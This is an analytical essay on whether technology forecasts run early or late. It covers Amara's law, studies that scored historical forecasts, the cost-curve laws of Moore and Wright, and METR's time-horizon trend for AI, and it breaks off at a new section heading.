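In 1965 the computer scientist J. C. R. Licklider was already calling it a "modern maxim" that people overestimate what can happen in one year and underestimate what can happen in five or ten. Bill Gates's version, which the quotation site WIST (2023) dates to 1996, compares two years with ten. Ridley thinks that people expect too much of the first ten years and too little of the first 20, and get it about right at 15. So Licklider and Gates would expect a forecast for ten years ahead to be too low, while Ridley would expect it to be too high.

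No one seems to have tested the law properly. A test would first have to define the two periods. It would then need forecasts, all made at the same time, of one quantity at several later dates, such as the share of households using a product. If the law holds, the forecasts should be too high for the early dates and too low for the late ones.

There is a simple reason why this might happen. Odlyzko notes that the use of a new technology tends to follow an S-shaped curve, slow at first, then fast, then slow again. Suppose that a forecaster expects use to rise by three percentage points a year, while the use of a successful technology actually follows the curve

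*f*(*t*) = 1 / (1 + e^(−0.4(*t* − 15)))

where *t* is the number of years since launch. Suppose also that only one in five such technologies succeeds and that nobody uses the other four.

| Years since launch | Forecast | Actual use of the one that succeeds | Average use of all five |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 15% | 2% | 0.4% |
| 10 | 30% | 12% | 2% |
| 15 | 45% | 50% | 10% |
| 20 | 60% | 88% | 18% |
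| 25 | 75% | 98% | 20% |

Forecasts for the successful technology fit Amara's law perfectly. They are too high at first and too low later, and the change comes just before year 15, as Ridley guessed. But for all five technologies taken together, the forecasts are too high at every date. The second half of the law, that people underestimate a technology in the long run, is about technologies that succeed. People who illustrate it nearly always choose successes, as Ridley does with electricity, steam locomotives and the internet.

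A forecast by Amara's own institute is a counterexample. In 1969 the institute told AT&T to expect three million Picturephones in the United States by 1985. By Ridley's reckoning, a forecast 16 years ahead should have been about right, but almost nobody had a Picturephone in 1985. The history of computers doesn't fit this view very well either. According to Schnaars and Carvalho, the pessimism came before the wild optimism.

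Gartner, a research firm, publishes a more detailed version of the same idea called the hype cycle. In this chart, a technology rises to a "peak of inflated expectations", falls into a "trough of disillusionment" and then climbs slowly to ordinary productive use. The venture capitalist Michael Mullany went through Gartner's annual charts from 2000 to 2016 and found more than 200 technologies, of which about 50 appeared in only one year. Just a handful had moved through the stages roughly as the model predicts. In 2024, The Economist estimated that perhaps a fifth of breakthrough technologies go through the whole cycle, and that six in ten of those that fall into the trough never come out.

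These checks are rough because Gartner's analysts place technologies on the chart by judgment and sometimes rename or drop an entry that is doing fine. Still, if the estimate is roughly right, disappointment is not a sign that a technology will succeed later, though people who quote Amara's law to defend a struggling technology tend to assume it is.

The law is more useful as an explanation of why forecasts go wrong. Digitopoly's *Amara's Law* (2026), a column on its economics, traces both errors to a habit of looking at the technology instead of the economy around it. Enthusiasts forget that a new product has to get past purchasing departments, training and established routines. They also forget that once thousands of firms have dealt with these obstacles, their separate experiments add up to something no one planned. In the column's example, digital music, compression worked well in the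 1990s, but licences and payment systems were missing. After the lawsuits over the file-sharing service Napster, it was reasonable to think that people had exaggerated the importance of digital music, but over the next two decades streaming reorganized the whole industry.

### AI as a normal technology

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor apply this kind of reasoning to AI. In *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025, they describe AI as a "normal" technology, while others treat it as something like a separate, possibly superintelligent species. They count electricity and the internet as normal technologies too, and say that the label does not understate AI's impact.

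Five months later, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) tried to clear up the confusion in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*. They warned that readers who had moved towards their view because OpenAI's GPT-5 disappointed them might not quite understand that view. The warning makes sense if the argument is about what happens after a model becomes capable, because the strength or weakness of one model would then be little evidence either way.

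Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) restate this view much more clearly in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, published in November. They expect AI's capabilities to keep improving quickly and call advanced AI transformative, but they think how fast people and organizations change will limit the pace of its effects more than how fast capabilities improve. They place themselves between technological determinists, who expect superintelligence to overcome every obstacle, and people who want AI to fit existing institutions as they are.

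Kapoor and colleagues use medicine as their main example. A determinist expects AI to cure nearly all diseases quickly. A sceptic answers that the bottleneck is clinical trials, which take years, rather than drug discovery. Kapoor and colleagues agree with the sceptic about the bottleneck but say that analysis should start there, by asking how to make trials faster. They predict delay, and they also want institutions to change in ways that would shorten it.

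They also take seriously the possibility that AI will automate AI research, which many forecasts of explosive progress depend on. They plan to measure it with long, open-ended tasks, because they see a growing gap between AI's performance on tasks with easily checked answers and its performance on messier ones. In their first tests, expert reviewers firmly rejected the research papers that AI agents wrote. This finding applies to the models of 2026, and they intend to repeat the tests as models improve.

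The pseudonymous blogger theahura (2026) disputes the whole approach in *AI is not a normal technology*, arguing that the only real disagreement left is whether AI will come to do everything humans can do, but better. If it does, no jobs will be left for humans; otherwise, some will. The blogger sees no reason to think any particular ability is beyond AI, including managing other AIs.

This is a good objection to relying too heavily on the history of electricity. An electric motor couldn't redesign the factory around it, so owners had to wait for people to work out how. A sufficiently capable AI could do much of that work itself and so supply some of its own complements. But theahura's argument is mainly about where AI will end up, while Kapoor and colleagues' is mainly about how fast it will get there. An AI that could do every job would still need permission to prescribe drugs, and a trial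 that follows patients for five years would still take five years. The speed depends largely on how many of the bottlenecks are shortages of skilled work, which AI could relieve, and how many are laws, physical waiting times or other people's consent.

### Late is not the same as wrong

The main reply to Schnaars is that many of the forecasts he counts as failures were only early. In 1968 several companies entered the fax machine market, expecting it to boom soon. One executive expected sales to reach 500,000 machines within a few years, though businesses at the time used only about 4,000 for correspondence. The boom came in the 1980s, and buyers bought nearly 300,000 machines in 1987. The forecasts for picture telephones and videotex, which he also counts as failures, were early too.

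Early forecasts of AI had the same problem. Open Philanthropy quotes the economist and AI pioneer Herbert Simon's 1957 prediction that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years. IBM's Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov, the reigning champion, in 1997. Under the Bryce rule the forecast fails by a wide margin, with a signed error of +30 years. Yet someone who concluded in 1970 that computers would never play chess that well would have been more wrong than Simon.

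How much a delay matters depends on who is using the forecast. An investor who could earn 10% a year elsewhere should value a dollar that arrives 20 years late at about 15 cents, so for a company, a forecast that is 20 years early can be as bad as one that never comes true. A government planning schools or safety laws has more reason to care about the eventual size of the change.

But the defence that a forecast was "early, not wrong" is too easy without a time limit. It could excuse the forecast of a power station on the moon for as long as anyone still considers building one. It also works only for forecasts that eventually came true, which again means selecting them by outcome. To make the defence credible, a forecaster would have to state in advance how large the effect should be and by what date its absence would count as a failure.

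### What would separate the two views

Wise (1976), in *The accuracy of technological forecasts, 1890–1940*, checked predictions that Americans made about technology over those 50 years. Predictions that things would stay the same should have done worse than predictions of change if people mostly dismissed what later mattered, and better if people mostly expected too much. Wise found no significant difference. This counts against a strong version of either view, although a mixture of both errors could produce the same result.

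A better test would start with a list of technologies drawn up before their outcomes were known, including ones that few people found exciting. Forecasters would estimate how many people would use each technology after 5, 10 and 20 years. On average, actual use would exceed the forecasts if the dismissal view is right and fall short of them if the enthusiasm view is right. If Amara's law holds, the forecasts would be too high in the short run and too low in the long run. The average should include the failures, but it would also be useful to count the largest successes separately, because a forecaster can be too optimistic about most technologies and still badly underrate the one that matters most.

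AI capability and AI use need separate forecasts. If models reach the predicted scores on time but firms use them less than forecasters expected, that would support Kapoor and colleagues' view. If use and its effects keep exceeding the forecasts, that would instead support the view that observers are dismissing AI.

Low use alone would be consistent with AI's effects being either late or simply small. The best way to tell which would be to look at organizations that have already rebuilt their work around AI, as factory owners eventually did with electric motors. If firms designed around AI from the start gain no more than firms that merely bought it, delay becomes a much less convincing explanation for the small gains.

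## Whether forecasts run early or late: evidence from scored collections

Finding out whether forecasters usually expect too much or too little requires checking every forecast in a document by the same rule and counting the failures as well as the successes. Researchers have done this at least half a dozen times since the 1970s and found that between 14% and 76% of forecasts succeeded. Much of that range comes from different definitions of success.

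### A hundred innovations for the year 2000

Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener's book *The Year 2000* (1967) lists 100 technical innovations that they thought very likely by the end of the century. Albright had eight experts grade each forecast on a scale where 1 was "Bingo", 2 "Okay", 3 "Not Yet", 4 "Oops" and 5 "What?" (Muehlhauser 2017). About 45% of the forecasts had an average grade of 2 or lower, which counted as accurate. The share was 80% in computing and communication, and no higher than 50% in any other field.

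The rule was so strict that a forecast failed if seven judges gave it a 2 and the eighth gave it a 3, for an average of 2.125. The judges disagreed most about vaguely worded forecasts, such as new techniques for keeping fit.

One of the four best-rated forecasts was cheap worldwide communication, "perhaps using satellites, lasers, and light pipes". An optical fibre is a light pipe, so by 1967 Kahn and Wiener had at least mentioned the complement that Bell Labs' patent lawyers failed to foresee. Of the four worst-rated forecasts, two were about human hibernation and one was about mining with nuclear explosives.

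Muehlhauser thought Albright's grading reasonable and did not redo it. He compared the result with Kahn and Wiener's confidence. They wrote that they would probably agree with 90–95% of the estimates on their list of a hundred innovations. They also listed 25 "less likely" innovations, with chances of up to about 83%, so they presumably put the first hundred above that. If they gave each of the hundred a 92.5% chance, their Brier score was 0.47, much worse than the 0.25 they would have got by saying 50% every time. Muehlhauser admits that the book is ambiguous about how far it was meant to predict the future, but on the natural reading, Kahn and Wiener expected about twice as many innovations as occurred.

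This supports the view that people expect too much, but the list could hardly have shown the opposite. Every item was a prediction that something would happen by 2000. An innovation that arrived in 1970 counted as a success even if the forecasters had expected it in 1999, and one they left out didn't count at all.

### Two ideas of success

Before the 2018 study for Open Philanthropy, Mullins's firm scored 300 technology forecasts for the US Defense Department, using the same 30% rule. Fye and colleagues (2013) tested nine attributes in *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts* and report that only the forecasting method and the time horizon significantly affected accuracy. About 38–39% of forecasts for the next ten years succeeded, compared with 14% of longer-term forecasts.

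Those figures appear in *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon* (Kott and Perconti, 2018), whose own result was far better. It assessed 81 forecasts of what military technology would be like in 2020, nearly all made at least 20 years ahead, and found an average accuracy of 76%.

Kott and Perconti, of the US Army Research Laboratory, collected forecasts from five sources published between 1991 and 2000, including a magazine article, a think-tank report and a novel. Ten senior army scientists graded the forecasts in their own fields. A forecast received full marks if, by 2020, anyone in a technologically developed country had built and tested the system it described, offered it for sale or put it into use, even as an experiment. Partly correct forecasts received partial marks.

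Most of the gap between 14% and 76% probably comes from how the studies treated dates. Suppose someone in 1996 predicted a weapon for 2020 and it appeared in 2005. Kott and Perconti would score the forecast as fully correct, because the weapon existed by 2020. It would fail under the 30% rule, which allows a 24-year forecast to be off by only about seven years. Kott and Perconti were harsh in one respect, because they deleted the forecasters' caveats, changing "possible if research goes well" to "will be available".

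They ignored how widely armies used each technology, reasoning that this depends on wars and politics. Their 76% therefore measures feasibility. A robot scout vehicle on trial anywhere in the world counted as a success, even if no army relied on one.

Like Albright, they found that information technology was easier to forecast. The average was 87% for sensors, command systems and electronic warfare, and 65% for weapons, vehicles and protection. Fye and colleagues also found that forecasts about computers and robots were more accurate than others, but could not explain why. Albright wondered whether the steady improvement of computer chips was the reason.

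| Study | Forecasts checked | What counted as success | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Albright | 100 innovations for 2000 | Average grade of 2 or lower from eight judges | About 45% |
| Fye and colleagues | 300 technology forecasts | Event within the 30% margin | 38–39% up to ten years ahead, 14% beyond |
| Kott and Perconti | 81 military technologies for 2020 | A working system by 2020, with part marks | 76% on average |
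| Mullins | 435 forecasts of ten years or more | Event within the 30% margin | 35% |

### Methods and documents in the Bryce study

Mullins checked the forecasts in the last row and compared the methods behind them. Only 128 of the 435 were about technology, and the others concerned population, the economy, energy, the environment and natural resources. A blind guess would have succeeded 21% of the time.

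| Method | Successes | Success rate | Where the forecasts came from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quantitative trends | 38 of 80 | 48% | Mostly three documents, with rates from 20% to 68% |
| Qualitative trends | 15 of 37 | 41% | One NASA report |
| Models | 41 of 109 | 38% | Five documents |
| Scenarios | 40 of 133 | 30% | Four main documents |
| Expert opinion | 10 of 61 | 16% | One RAND report, except for one forecast |

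(Two smaller groups make up the total: seven forecasts from a report that combined several methods, all successful, and eight from reviews of other sources, one of which succeeded.)

Of the 61 expert forecasts in the table, 60 come from a 1964 report by Theodore Gordon and Olaf Helmer of RAND, a US research institute. These forecasts seem to be less accurate than guesswork or simple extrapolation from past data. That might be due to the use of expert opinion, to when the forecasts were made, to the questions these experts answered or to how they worded their answers. No analysis of this data can separate those explanations, because it includes only one expert forecast from any other source.

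The RAND questions were probably harder, too. About a quarter of the RAND forecasts looked 36 years ahead, and they covered developments such as general immunization against viral and bacterial diseases. By contrast, half of the quantitative trend forecasts were United Nations projections of urban and rural population, which rarely changes direction suddenly.

Success rates also vary as much between documents that use the same method as they do between methods. Among quantitative trend forecasts, 19 of the 28 in NASA's *Outlook for Space* succeeded, but only 2 of the 10 from the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization did. Outside *Outlook for Space*, 19 of the 52 quantitative trend forecasts succeeded, or 37%, which is no better than the rate for models.

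Mullins concludes that all the methods beat an uninformed guess, but the test does not show this for expert opinion. A method failed the test only if it did clearly worse than guessing. Expert opinion scored below the 21% expected from guessing, but not by enough to rule out bad luck, so it passed. The other four methods in the table beat 21% by more than luck would easily explain.

The finding that forecasts were about equally accurate at every time horizon has a similar problem. The success rate was 34% for ten-year forecasts and 36% for those of more than 20 years. But the 30% margin widens with the horizon, so a blind guess would succeed only 12% of the time at ten years and 32% at thirty. Ten-year forecasts therefore did much better than chance, while the longest-range ones did only slightly better. This is more consistent with the earlier finding by Fye and colleagues that accuracy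 falls as the horizon lengthens than Mullins's summary suggests.

### Events that came early and events that never came

Mullins removed 12 forecasts with extreme errors before analyzing the dates, which left 423. The predicted event had happened in 236 of these. Weighting Mullins's averages for each method by the number of forecasts gives an average absolute error of about six years. On average, the events that happened came about one year earlier than predicted.

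Fye and colleagues had also found errors in both directions about equally often. In 2012, the same firm scored a much larger set of 2,092 technology forecasts. According to *Some historical evaluations of forecasting*, events in that set tended to happen sooner than forecasters expected. None of the three studies found that successful technologies usually arrive later than forecast, which is the pattern one would expect if forecasters were simply impatient.

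But these averages leave out the other 187 forecasts, 44% of the total, whose events have no date. The median, which is the error of the middle forecast when all are ranked by error from earliest to latest, can include them. If we count the 187 undated events as later than all the dated ones, the middle forecast is the 212th of 423. That is close to the late end of the 236 with dates, so the typical forecast was several years too optimistic.

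This calculation is a little unfair to the forecasters. Some of the 187 were predictions that a situation would continue, and when one of those failed, the analysts did not look for a date. Others concerned quantities such as growth rates, for which "late" doesn't mean much. Even so, it would take many such cases to bring the median forecast back to zero.

The RAND experts made both errors. Excluding the extreme cases, 39 of the 58 events they predicted had not happened, and the other 19 had happened about six years sooner than they expected. Their record could therefore be cited as evidence that people expect too much or that they underrate what later succeeds.

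The early arrivals may partly reflect analysts' misreadings of the forecasts. Of the 12 extreme errors that Mullins removed, nine were events that happened much earlier than forecast, and by the analysts' dates, five of those had already happened when the forecasters wrote. The forecasters may have overlooked what already existed, as the 1940 committee on gas turbines did, but it is at least as likely that they meant something more advanced than the analysts supposed.

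In the 2018 data, only 33% of the events forecast by experts had happened, compared with 67% of those in the quantitative trend forecasts. This is weak evidence against Fye and colleagues' earlier suggestion that experts are best at predicting whether an event will happen and quantitative methods are best at predicting when, because the expert forecasts all came from one document.

### Three science-fiction writers and Ray Kurzweil

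Scores for individual futurists depend even more on the grader. In *The Track Record of Futurists Seems ... Fine* (2022), Holden Karnofsky, then co-chief executive of Open Philanthropy, published a study he had commissioned from the consultancy Arb Research. The study covered Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein, whom Karnofsky chose because they were famous for their stories rather than for accurate predictions. Arb searched about a third of their nonfiction and graded the predictions it found as right, wrong, or ambiguous (including near misses).

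On predictions for at least 30 years ahead, Asimov was right 44% of the time, Clarke 47% and Heinlein 32%, excluding ambiguous cases. Counting the ambiguous cases as wrong lowers these figures to 35%, 40% and 28%, and counting them as right raises them to 56%, 54% and 39%. Asimov's score therefore ranges from about a third to more than half, depending only on how ambiguous cases are counted.

The programmer Dan Luu is a much stricter grader. The entrepreneur Peter Diamandis had credited the inventor Ray Kurzweil with 86% accuracy, counting 115 of 147 predictions as correct and another 12 as "essentially correct". Luu went through the Wikipedia list that Diamandis had cited, read the predictions literally, and found that 4 of the 59 he could grade (7%) were right. Karnofsky cites two other gradings, both of predictions that Kurzweil made in 1999. The predictions for 2009 split about evenly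 between true or weakly true and false or weakly false. Among those for 2019, the false ones outnumbered the true ones by almost three to one.

Kurzweil predicted that robotic legs would let paraplegic people walk by the early 2000s. Luu marked this wrong because hardly anyone was using such devices even in 2022, although he allowed that a prototype might have existed. Kott and Perconti would have given the prediction full marks if a prototype had passed its tests by the deadline, because they graded feasibility, while Luu was grading something closer to consequence. Kurzweil's wording doesn't settle which standard is right.

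A forecaster can also raise a score by adding safe predictions. Heinlein got credit for saying that nobody would invent time travel, and Luu noticed that Kurzweil's few successes were mostly unremarkable, such as the absence of a great economic collapse. Arb tried to correct for this by rating how far each prediction departed from what people already believed. On the predictions rated hardest, Asimov was right 10 times out of 21, Clarke 14 out of 24 and Heinlein once out of 17. These ratings also depend on hindsight, since the graders had to imagine what was obvious in 1950 or 1964.

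Even the number of predictions in a text is uncertain. In *Automating Arb's Big Three Report*, Spicer used OpenAI's o1 model to extract the technology predictions from a newspaper article by Asimov, and the count varied between 12 and 17 from run to run. In a typical run, ten predictions matched ones on Arb's list, and the model gave seven of those ten the same score as Arb. It generally scored predictions more harshly than Arb did.

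Karnofsky thinks the three writers' record is mediocre but far from hopeless, especially since they seem to have put little effort into their predictions. This is fair for Asimov, who wrote in 1964 that by 2014 people would read documents and books on the screens of their telephones. But we can't tell whether 44% is impressive without someone else's forecasts of the same events. Most of the predictions had no clear date, so Arb usually filled in the writer's average time horizon. The study is therefore very weak evidence about whether the writers' forecasts ran early or late.

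### Capabilities and their effects

Arb's data are more useful for comparing types of prediction, because the same people graded every prediction. Arb separated predictions about what a technology could do from those about how it would interact with the economy or culture. Subtracting the results for the first group from Karnofsky's totals gives the record for the second.

| Writer | Right about capabilities | Right about economic or cultural interactions |
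|---|---|---|
| Asimov | 11 of 15 (73%) | 12 of 37 (32%) |
| Clarke | 85 of 167 (51%) | 44 of 110 (40%) |
| Heinlein | 14 of 34 (41%) | 5 of 26 (19%) |
| All three | 110 of 216 (51%) | 61 of 173 (35%) |

All three writers did better on capabilities. If the predictions were independent, a gap of 16 percentage points would be unlikely to be due to chance in a sample this large. But they are not fully independent, because a writer may repeat one mistaken idea in several essays. The predictions about society may also have been bolder.

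Wise found the same pattern in a different collection, American predictions from 1890–1940. Fewer than half had come true or were coming true, and predictions of a technology's effects were significantly less accurate than predictions of technical change. Experts in a field did no better than anyone else. Accuracy varied widely by subject, as Albright also found. *Learning from Past Forecasts and Assessments*, a textbook chapter, gives Wise's success rates for 18 areas of technology, which ranged from 18% for housing to 78% for the most accurately predicted area.

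These two collections are the best quantitative evidence so far that a technology's consequences are harder to predict than its feasibility and performance. They are consistent with Jill Lepore's impression that most of the machines forecast in 1968 arrived but did not have the expected effects. Neither study shows whether forecasters expected too much social change or too little, because either error would have been marked wrong.

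Few studies score forecasts of adoption, though adoption is easier to measure than social effects. Kott and Perconti describe TechCast, a project that forecasts when a technology will reach 30% adoption in industrialized countries. TechCast reported average errors of only about three years in one direction and one year in the other for forecasts ten years ahead. If that is right, adoption is much more predictable than the other studies suggest. But the project apparently relied on experts' opinions about whether a technology had reached 30%, and like the other studies, it scored only the technologies it had chosen to follow.

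### Technologies that nobody mentioned

A grader can count it as a mistake when a forecaster predicts a technology that never arrives, but has nothing to grade when a technology arrives that the forecaster never mentioned. Every collection described here leaves out these *errors of omission*. Kott and Perconti call this perhaps a far more profound limitation of their study than the difficulties of grading. They consider failing to foresee a technology just as serious as wrongly predicting one, because an enemy's new weapon could surprise a country that failed to foresee it.

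The assessors judged 66 of the 81 forecasts, or 81%, at least half right, but this success rate doesn't measure how many important technologies the forecasters missed. If the forecasts covered 66 of 80 important new military technologies by 2020, the forecasters missed 14. If there were 660 such technologies, they missed 594.

Organizations also tend to leave out events they failed to foresee when they review their own forecasts. *What we got wrong*, published by the European Union Institute for Security Studies (EUISS), examined events the institute had expected that did not happen, and expressly excluded events it had missed, such as the Arab Spring and Brexit.

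Someone who didn't mention mobile phones in 1967 may have dismissed them, but may also never have thought about them or had only a page to fill. Measuring dismissals requires forecasts that something won't happen, and the Bryce data contain none. Kott and Perconti's list has at least two, both from the defence analyst Michael O'Hanlon, who expected that neither laser weapons nor electromagnetic guns would be available on ground or air platforms by 2020. Other forecasters on the same list expected both. Kott and Perconti also describe a set of 18 scenarios for mental health care from 1981, in which forecasters expected nine to happen and nine not to. After 30 years, they were right about 13 of the 18, but 18 scenarios in one field of medicine are too few to support conclusions about technology in general.

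The collections support the view that people expect too much, because a large share of the events forecasters predicted did not happen. They give less support to the claim that people expect things too soon, since the events that did happen came at about the predicted time or slightly earlier. Forecasters' optimism seems to lie mainly in expecting things that never happen. The collections provide almost no test of the other side of the dispute, the view that observers dismiss what later matters.

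Muehlhauser (2019), in *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, was more pessimistic about how much anyone can learn from such exercises. He reviewed several of these studies for Open Philanthropy and found that forecasters were often too vague, seldom gave probabilities and left no baseline for comparison. These are good reasons to distrust small differences between success rates, but they matter less for a result like Kahn and Wiener's, where the gap between confidence and outcome is very large.

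Probabilities would be most useful for forecasts that dismiss a technology, because giving something a 5% chance records the forecaster's doubt. *Long‐range subjective‐probability forecasts of slow‐motion variables in world politics* (Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, 2024) scored judgments from 1988 and 1997 about the risk of slow, rare changes, such as the spread of nuclear weapons, over periods of up to 25 years. A similar study of technology would ask every participant about every item on a list, including the dull ones. Low probabilities would then count against a forecaster when the technology succeeded and in the forecaster's favour when it failed.

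Researchers could measure omissions without waiting 25 years by rechecking the documents that Bryce has already scored. People who had not read the forecasts would list the largest new product categories of 2000 by sales. Others would then search the documents for each category and record whether the forecasters mentioned it, how much use they expected and whether they dismissed it. These records and the existing count of failures would together cover both kinds of error in the same forecasters. A list based on sales would miss inventions that people use without paying for, such as email, so it would also need a measure of use.

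## Whether extrapolating trends beats judgment

In the Bryce data, forecasts based on quantitative trends succeeded three times as often as those based on expert opinion, but the experts had answered different and probably harder questions. A fairer comparison would give both methods the same question, such as what a product will cost, because many industries have recorded costs for decades. *Trend extrapolation* means forecasting that a measured rate of change will continue. A researcher can apply it to prices up to 1990, for example, and check the forecast against later prices.

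### Two rules for falling costs

Gordon Moore of Intel predicted that the number of transistors on a chip would double every two years. The general version of *Moore's law* is that a product's cost falls by a constant percentage each year:

*c*(*t*) = *c*₀ e^(−*kt*)

Here *c*₀ is the starting cost, *t* is time in years and *k* is the rate at which the cost falls. *Wright's law*, which Theodore Wright proposed for aircraft in 1936, makes cost depend on experience instead of time:

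*c*(*x*) = *c*₁ *x*^(−*w*)

In this formula, *x* is the number of units that makers have produced so far (cumulative production), *c*₁ is the cost of the first unit, and *w* sets how fast the makers learn. Each doubling of *x* multiplies the cost by 2^(−*w*).

Suppose a device now costs $100, and each doubling of cumulative production cuts its cost by 20%, which makes *w* about 0.32. If cumulative production doubles every two years, Wright's law predicts a cost of $51 after six years. Moore's law gives the same answer by extrapolating the 20% fall every two years. The two laws give different forecasts only if cumulative production starts growing at a different rate. If sales slump and it takes six years to double, Wright's law predicts $80, while Moore's law still predicts $51.

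Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2013), in *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress*, tested six such rules on 62 technologies, ranging from transistors to beer, with 10 to 39 years of data for each. They fitted each rule to the data before a past date, then forecast the costs after it. Wright's law did best, with Moore's close behind. The differences between rules were about a tenth as large as the differences between technologies, so accuracy depended much more on the technology being forecast than on which of the better rules was used. One rule, which combined time and production, fitted past costs well but made such erratic forecasts that Nagy and colleagues dropped it from the comparison.

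Moore's and Wright's laws were almost equally accurate because cumulative production grew roughly exponentially in almost every industry. When production grows this way, *w* is *k* divided by the growth rate of production, and the two rules make almost the same forecast. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) reports that their errors usually have the same direction and a similar size, so agreement between them is little reason for extra confidence.

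Anyone who uses Wright's law also has to forecast production, which means forecasting how much of the product people will want. *From Sputnik to Starship*, a 2026 study of rocket launches, projects that the cost of putting a kilogram into orbit will fall from about $3,800 to $300 by 2040. This assumes that the total weight launched annually keeps growing by 13.3% a year, as it did from 2010 to 2025. If nobody finds a reason to launch that much, the cost will not fall that far by then, even if the law is right. Predicting how much a technology will improve can therefore depend on predicting how much it will matter to people.

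### How wrong a trend line should be

Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, worked out how large the errors of such forecasts ought to be. They treated the logarithm of cost as a *random walk with drift*. Each year it changes by a steady amount (the drift) plus a random shock, and later shocks do not systematically undo earlier ones. The forecaster estimates the drift from the last *m* yearly changes and continues it for *h* years. If *s* is the standard deviation of the shocks, the variance of the forecast's error is about

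*s*²(*h* + *h*²/*m*)

The *h* term comes from future shocks, and the *h*²/*m* term comes from misjudging the drift. The second term grows faster because a wrong slope takes the forecast further off every year.

With *s* = 0.1 and *m* = 10, the variance two years ahead is 0.01 × 2.4, or 0.024. Its square root is 0.155, and since these are logarithms, the typical error is a factor of e^0.155, or about 1.17. Ten years ahead, the typical error is a factor of about 1.56, so if the forecast is $100, the actual cost will typically fall between $64 and $156.

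Farmer and Lafond checked this with 6,391 forecasts for 53 technologies, looking up to 20 years ahead. Errors grew with the horizon much as the formula predicts, but the squared errors were about twice as large as predicted, because a good or bad year tends to be followed by another like it. Allowing for this raises the factors in the example to about 1.20 and 1.81.

For forecasts up to 11 years ahead, costs showed no significant tendency to fall faster or slower than the trend implied. At longer horizons, progress was slightly slower than forecast, though there was much less data. So people who extended these trends for a decade would not have consistently overestimated or underestimated progress.

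That result comes from a selected set of technologies. Farmer and Lafond started with 66 and dropped 13 whose costs had not clearly fallen over the whole period, including nuclear electricity, which had become more expensive. A forecaster at the start of the period could not have known which ones to drop.

A *no-change forecast*, which says that the latest value will persist, is a useful minimum standard. If the cost follows a random walk with drift, this forecast has an average squared error of *s*²*h* + *k*²*h*². Comparing this with the earlier formula shows that the trend line should do better whenever *k* is greater than *s*/√*m*, however far ahead one looks. The price of solar panels fell by about 10% a year, with shocks of about 15%. With 33 yearly changes, the threshold is under 3%, so the trend line should do better. The US price of corn fell by only about 2% a year, with shocks of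 17%. The threshold is about 3%, so the no-change forecast should do better for corn.

Farmer and Lafond also found that technologies that improve faster have larger shocks. Transistor costs had an *s* of 0.24, so a ten-year forecast would typically be off by a factor of nearly three. But at their average rate, those costs would fall about 150-fold over the same period, so the forecast would still be very informative.

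### Experts and cost curves

In 2021, Meng and colleagues compared trend extrapolation with expert judgment in forecasting the costs of energy technologies. *Experience rates of current and future geothermal power technologies* summarizes their finding that projections from experience curves, which apply Wright's law to past data, outperformed *expert elicitation*, a set procedure for collecting forecasts from specialists. Both methods mostly underestimated progress. *Clean technology cost projections* describes many other energy forecasts as overly pessimistic too, especially those for solar panels and batteries.

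This is some of the best evidence for a version of the dismissal view, but it covers only costs in one sector. Experts have also been too optimistic. Farmer and Lafond cite forecasts that underestimated US nuclear costs by a factor of about three for several decades. It would be hard to correct both mistakes by telling energy experts to be more optimistic or more pessimistic.

Judgment may be more useful for choosing which past technologies to compare a new one with. A new technology has no cost history to extend, and experts are poor at guessing its future cost. The geothermal study describes a method by Sievert and colleagues in which experts instead judge how complex a component's design is and how much it must be customized for each buyer. The researchers then look up how quickly costs fell for similar technologies and use those rates to project future costs. In tests on solar power and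 onshore wind, the projected ranges overlapped 83–100% with actual costs.

### A trend in life expectancy

In his 2001 essay *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, Ray Kurzweil wrote that human life expectancy had grown by a few days a year in the 18th century and a couple of weeks a year in the 19th, and was now growing by almost half a year every year. He expected the annual gain to exceed a full year within a decade. But US life expectancy rose from about 77 years in 2001 to just under 79 in 2011, or roughly two months a year.

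Life expectancy had begun to rise more slowly long before he wrote. In the United States it rose about 21 years between 1900 and 1950, from 47 to 68, but only about nine in the next half-century. Comparing whole centuries hid the slowdown, and a curve through those three figures pointed upwards.

Life expectancy at birth is also an average over everyone born, and much of its early growth came from preventing the deaths of infants and children. Once very few children die, further gains have to come mainly from keeping older people alive, which is a different medical problem. Kurzweil's readers presumably wanted to know how long they would live, but the growth in the historical figures largely reflected more children surviving.

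A forecaster acting in good faith can often find a respectable model that produces the number they hope for. *The structure of technological learning*, a 2026 study of equipment for making hydrogen from water, shows that several defensible versions of Wright's law give substantially different costs even with the same learning rate. For example, one version might assume that every country learns from all the others, and another that each learns alone. Testing the curve on old data before using it helps, as it did with the rule that Nagy and colleagues rejected.

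### METR's time horizon

The trend line people cite most often in arguments about AI comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) introduced the *time horizon*, the length of task a model can complete at a given success rate. Task length here means the time a skilled human needs, not the time the AI spends.

METR pays professionals to attempt tasks, mostly in software, and records how long they take. It then runs each AI model on the same tasks and fits a curve. If a task takes people *t* hours, the model's chance of success is

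1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^*β*)

where *h* is the 50% time horizon and *β* determines how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. Suppose that *h* is two hours and *β* is 1. The model has an even chance on a two-hour task, an 80% chance on a half-hour task and a 20% chance on an eight-hour one. Its 80% time horizon is therefore half an hour.

Tasks that take people the same amount of time vary a lot in difficulty for an AI model. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* puts the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5, released in August 2025, at about two hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that took people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

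The original paper found that the 50% horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that by November 2026 the horizon was doubling about every 3.6 months and had reached roughly a human work week with models such as GPT-6 Astra.

### Exponential growth or an S-curve

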